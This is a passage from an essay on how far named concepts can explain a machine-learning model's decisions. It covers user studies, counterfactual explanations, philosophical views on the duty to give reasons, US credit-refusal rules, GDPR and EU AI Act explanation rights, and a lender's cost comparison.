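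If a classifier recognised bathrooms by first recognising toilets, one would expect toilets to be easier to learn than bathrooms. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore treat ease of learning as a necessary condition for a correct explanation. That is probably too strict, because a network could rely on several clues that it detects rather badly. If five independent clues are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 84% of the time. Poor or inconsistent labels could also account for some of the low figures. Still, a concept that a network can barely detect is a doubtful explanation for its decision, however well the concept predicts that decision.

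### How many concepts people can follow

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested 125 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Most had little knowledge of machine learning. Each participant saw ten pictures. Three groups received a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts, marked which ones were in each picture, and saw how their marks added up to a score for each of four types of scene. A fourth group saw no concepts, only ten example pictures for each type. Everyone had to work out which type the classifier had chosen.

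| Explanation | Median time per picture | Concepts in the picture that people recognised | Correct type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the three concept groups, the last column gives the type with the highest total when the researchers added up the participants' marks. They used only pictures for which correct marks would have led to the classifier's choice, so a participant who marked everything correctly would have scored 100%. With eight concepts, participants scored about 35 points below that, even though the explanation they were applying fully accounted for the classifier's choice. Completeness scores and accuracy gaps don't include this loss.

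In a second part, participants saw how many predictions an explanation with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts would get right, and chose the one they preferred. Most chose 8 (28%), 16 (33%) or 32 (21%), and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend fewer than 32. The bottleneck models that nearly match ordinary classifiers use far more, with an average of 145 patterns in Stammer and colleagues' image models. A model can therefore have almost no gap and still be too complex for a lay person to follow, so the gap can understate what cannot be explained to a lay person as well as overstate it.

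A borrower who is refused a loan has an easier task than these participants, because she doesn't have to search a picture for 32 things, and a notice can name the three variables that counted most in her case even if the model uses twelve. The limit matters more for someone who wants to understand the whole rule, such as an auditor or a journalist.

### Explanations that are not lists of concepts

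The group with example pictures did almost as well as the concept groups and took less time. The study can't show that examples are as good, because results varied a lot from person to person. If the four groups were of equal size, the 4.8-point difference between the eight-concept group and the examples group has a standard error of about 7 points. But the study does show that people without any list of concepts can predict a model's choices well above the 25% they would get by guessing. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's moves and the people who learned to sort mug shots also picked up something before anybody had named it.

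Pictures can also explain a model less well than words. The review by Yeh and colleagues describes an experiment with photographs of objects such as cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption printed at the bottom. Some models relied on the object and others on the caption, and the researchers checked which by testing each model with only one of the two. Fifty people then tried to tell the models apart. With saliency maps, which highlight pixels, 52% got it right, about the same as guessing. With scores for how strongly the named concepts affected the model, they were nearly always right.

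A third kind of explanation does not use the surrogate. The lender can change one entry in an applicant's file, run the model again, and report the result: "We would have approved the loan if your monthly income had been $400 higher." Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. It is in plain words, and it is true of the model itself however large the gap is. So even if the twelve variables could predict none of the model's hard decisions, the lender could still give many of the people it refused a true and useful explanation.

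Explaining a refusal by the changes that would reverse it has limits. If the lender raises the income entry and leaves the bank statements alone, the model receives a file that no real applicant could have, and its answer may mean little. Many changes would usually reverse a refusal, and somebody has to choose which to report. For some applicants, no reasonable change to the named entries will reverse it. The lender could calculate the share of such refusals, which seems a better measure of what it can't explain than the 20% gap.

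### What a duty to give reasons requires

How much of this matters depends on why people are owed reasons. In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh bases the right on an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy. People subject to an institution's rules need to know enough about them to plan how to get a good outcome and, after a bad one, to spot mistakes and hold the institution to account. On this view, someone refused a loan needs reasons she can act on, not a full account of how the decision was made.

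A practical test is whether people who act on their notices are later approved. If most are, the unnamed part of the model does little damage to their ability to plan, even if the accuracy gap is large. But suppose a notice cites missed payments, the applicant catches up on them, and the model refuses her again because her account still runs out before payday. The stated reasons were then inadequate for her, whatever the completeness score.

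Seth Lazar, also a philosopher, argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2024) that people who use computational systems to exercise power over others owe explanations to the community as well as to the person they decided about. They need legitimacy and proper authority, which depend on publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the political community must be able to determine that the power is legitimate. On this view, the unexplained part of a model's judgment is a problem mainly when it could hide something that bears on legitimacy. It might, for example, include features like the ones the networks used to recognise patients' race in X-rays, which nobody could identify. A gap of half a point could hide a proxy for race just as well as a gap of 7 points.

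Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas raise a problem that would remain even if there were no gap. Their 2018 article, *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, distinguishes inscrutable rules, which are too complicated for anyone to follow, from nonintuitive rules, which people can follow but which make no sense to them. At best, the gap measures something like inscrutability. The lender could close its gap by adding the variable "came through this broker", and the resulting rule would be clear, but nobody could say why an applicant's broker should count against her. Selbst and Barocas conclude that people who want to judge a rule also need to know why its makers built it that way, so they want developers to document their choices. Their argument seems right, and it is a serious objection to treating a completeness score as a measure of justification.

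In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), the bioethicist Alex John London argues for putting accuracy first. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and they prescribe lithium for mood disorders without a settled explanation of why it helps. Some treatments with convincing explanations have also turned out to be harmful. London argues that careful evidence that a system is reliable for a specific task matters more than explaining how it reaches its answers, and that insisting on interpretable models may mean less accurate decisions for patients. On this view, the gap is a reason to keep the part of the model's judgment that nameable concepts don't account for.

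This argument is strong for diagnosis when the evidence is as good as it is for aspirin, but it often isn't. The pneumonia models that learned where an X-ray had been taken would have passed a test on records from their own hospitals. London's argument is also weaker for loans and bail. A patient and her doctor both want the right diagnosis, and she can decline the treatment. A borrower and her lender want different things, and she can't decline the decision. She wants to know whether the lender treated her properly, which a good record over thousands of applicants doesn't show.

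### The reasons people give for their own decisions

A common reply is that human deciders do no better. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues defend a version of it in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), arguing that people apply a double standard when they expect more transparency from algorithms than from one another.

There is good evidence that people's stated reasons are incomplete. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four pairs of stockings that were in fact identical. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left, but none of them mentioned position as a reason. The judges whose decisions followed defendants' faces presumably didn't record a heavy face as a reason either.

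This shows that a duty to give reasons can't require complete ones, because no human decider has ever given them. A gap above zero is therefore not by itself an objection to a model. But the reply doesn't excuse the lender from giving reasons. When a loan officer writes "unstable income", she commits herself to a standard, and her manager can ask why the same thing didn't stop the next applicant. Her reason holds her to that standard even if it is a poor account of how she decided. A reason that a program attaches to a model's output holds the lender to a standard only if the lender is willing to be bound by it.

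A model with a hidden bias applies it to every applicant, while the quirks of fifty loan officers partly cancel out. But the lender can run its model on a thousand altered copies of one file and see which edits change the answer, and nobody can do that with a loan officer. Because a model's stated reasons are so much easier to check, it seems fair to expect more of them.

### What the law requires

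US law requires lenders to give accurate reasons when they refuse credit, but it doesn't specify how much of the decision those reasons must cover. According to the CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B, the rule behind refusal notices, a lender can't just tell an applicant that she failed to reach a qualifying score, and listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help her. The lender must also disclose a principal reason even if she may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. The interpretation's example is the age of a car, which Selbst and Barocas would call a nonintuitive reason.

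The interpretation also describes a way for a lender that adds up points to choose the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, and picks the factors where she fell furthest short. Suppose the averages are 35 points for payment history, 33 for income and 12 for length of residence, and she has 10, 30 and 5. Her shortfalls are 25, 3 and 7, so payment history comes first and length of residence second.

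A lender's notice has to give the principal reasons for a decision, so two models with the same 7-point gap can differ in whether the lender can write an adequate notice. In one model, the gap comes from thousands of weak patterns, none of which lowers any applicant's score by more than a point, so the lender can name every principal reason. In the other, the gap comes from a single unnamed pattern that lowers some applicants' scores by 30 points. That pattern is the principal reason for those applicants, and a notice that cites payment history instead omits it.

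Article 15(1)(h) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The leading case is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. The agency gave her a score that made her look very creditworthy, and told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. The explanation she received pointed to the opposite decision, like the explanations the lender's predictor would give its 65 applicants.

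An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the agency to hand over her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and a list of scores for the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result. The Court of Justice instead held that she has a right to learn the "procedure and principles actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, and the system's complexity doesn't excuse the agency from explaining it. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation. If the agency claims that the information includes trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much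 she may see.

The words "actually applied" rule out an account based on a surrogate that disagrees with the model, and they make it risky to rely on one that merely agrees with it. The Court also says that the right covers all relevant information about the procedure, so a claimant could argue that an account with a large remainder is not enough. But the judgment sets no percentage, and it is hard to read one into it because the Court accepted a counterfactual.

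The right belongs to people subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. Arthur Cox, an Irish law firm, notes that an earlier judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA extended this to credit scores that another company "draws strongly" on when making a decision. So a lender can't avoid the duty just by having an employee pass on the score.

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a separate right to an explanation for decisions that people make based on an AI system's output. It covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and applies to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Again, there is no minimum share of the model's judgment that the explanation must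 account for, so a bank might satisfy "main elements" with reasons that recover far less than 80% of its model's accuracy.

It is unclear when the right in Article 86 takes effect. The web page *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), and postponed the requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III to 2 December 2027. The amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general date. Article 86 isn't among the exceptions, but the section that defines which systems are high-risk is. So the right seems to apply formally already, while the classification it depends on doesn't apply until December 2027. Until a court or the European Commission settles the point, it would be unwise to rely on the right before that date. The law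 firm COBALT lists creditworthiness assessment among the postponed uses.

Borrowers lose little from the delay if a machine makes the decision, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR in place (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The delay matters more when a person decides with a model's help, since the GDPR right may not apply.

### What the accuracy gap can tell an institution

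The lender could avoid most of these difficulties by dropping its model and deciding with the twelve variables. The named predictor would then be the decision rule, so its explanation would give the real reason for every decision. The accuracy gap estimates how much accuracy the lender would lose by switching, and estimating this loss is the gap's best use.

Suppose both programs make equal numbers of the two kinds of mistake, a default costs the lender $8,000, and turning away a good borrower costs it $1,000 in lost profit. Suppose also that the model is right in 100 of the 130 earlier disagreements. The lender then has three options for its 1,000 applicants.

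| Decision rule | Good borrowers refused | Bad loans approved | Extra cost to the lender | Refusals that the twelve variables support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model alone | 75 | 75 | – | 435 of 500 |
| The twelve variables alone | 110 | 110 | $315,000 | 500 of 500 |
| Refuse only if both would refuse | 60 | 125 | $385,000 | 435 of 435 |

The 7-point gap determines the cost of the second option once each of the two kinds of mistake has a price. It can't determine the cost of the third, which depends on where the two programs disagree. The third option costs the lender the most, but it turns away the fewest good borrowers, and every refusal has reasons that at least support it.

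The estimate for the second option is probably too high. With the thirteenth variable and her other improvements, the predictor was right 83% of the time, which cuts the extra cost to $90,000. The $225,000 difference is a rough measure of the value of looking for those improvements. If some of the model's advantage comes from a shortcut such as the broker's old form, some of the extra cost would also reflect the loss of accuracy the lender never really had.

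The figures don't account for what applicants do with the reasons they are given. Using the twelve variables alone, the lender refuses 110 good borrowers, 35 more than with the model. If a third of those 110 could use a clear and accurate notice to show that the lender had a fact wrong, about 37 would get their loans, leaving 73 refused, slightly fewer than the model's 75. Some bad borrowers would also succeed, and applicants can contest the model's refusals too, though with less information. The lender could find out how often appeals succeed by keeping a record of them.
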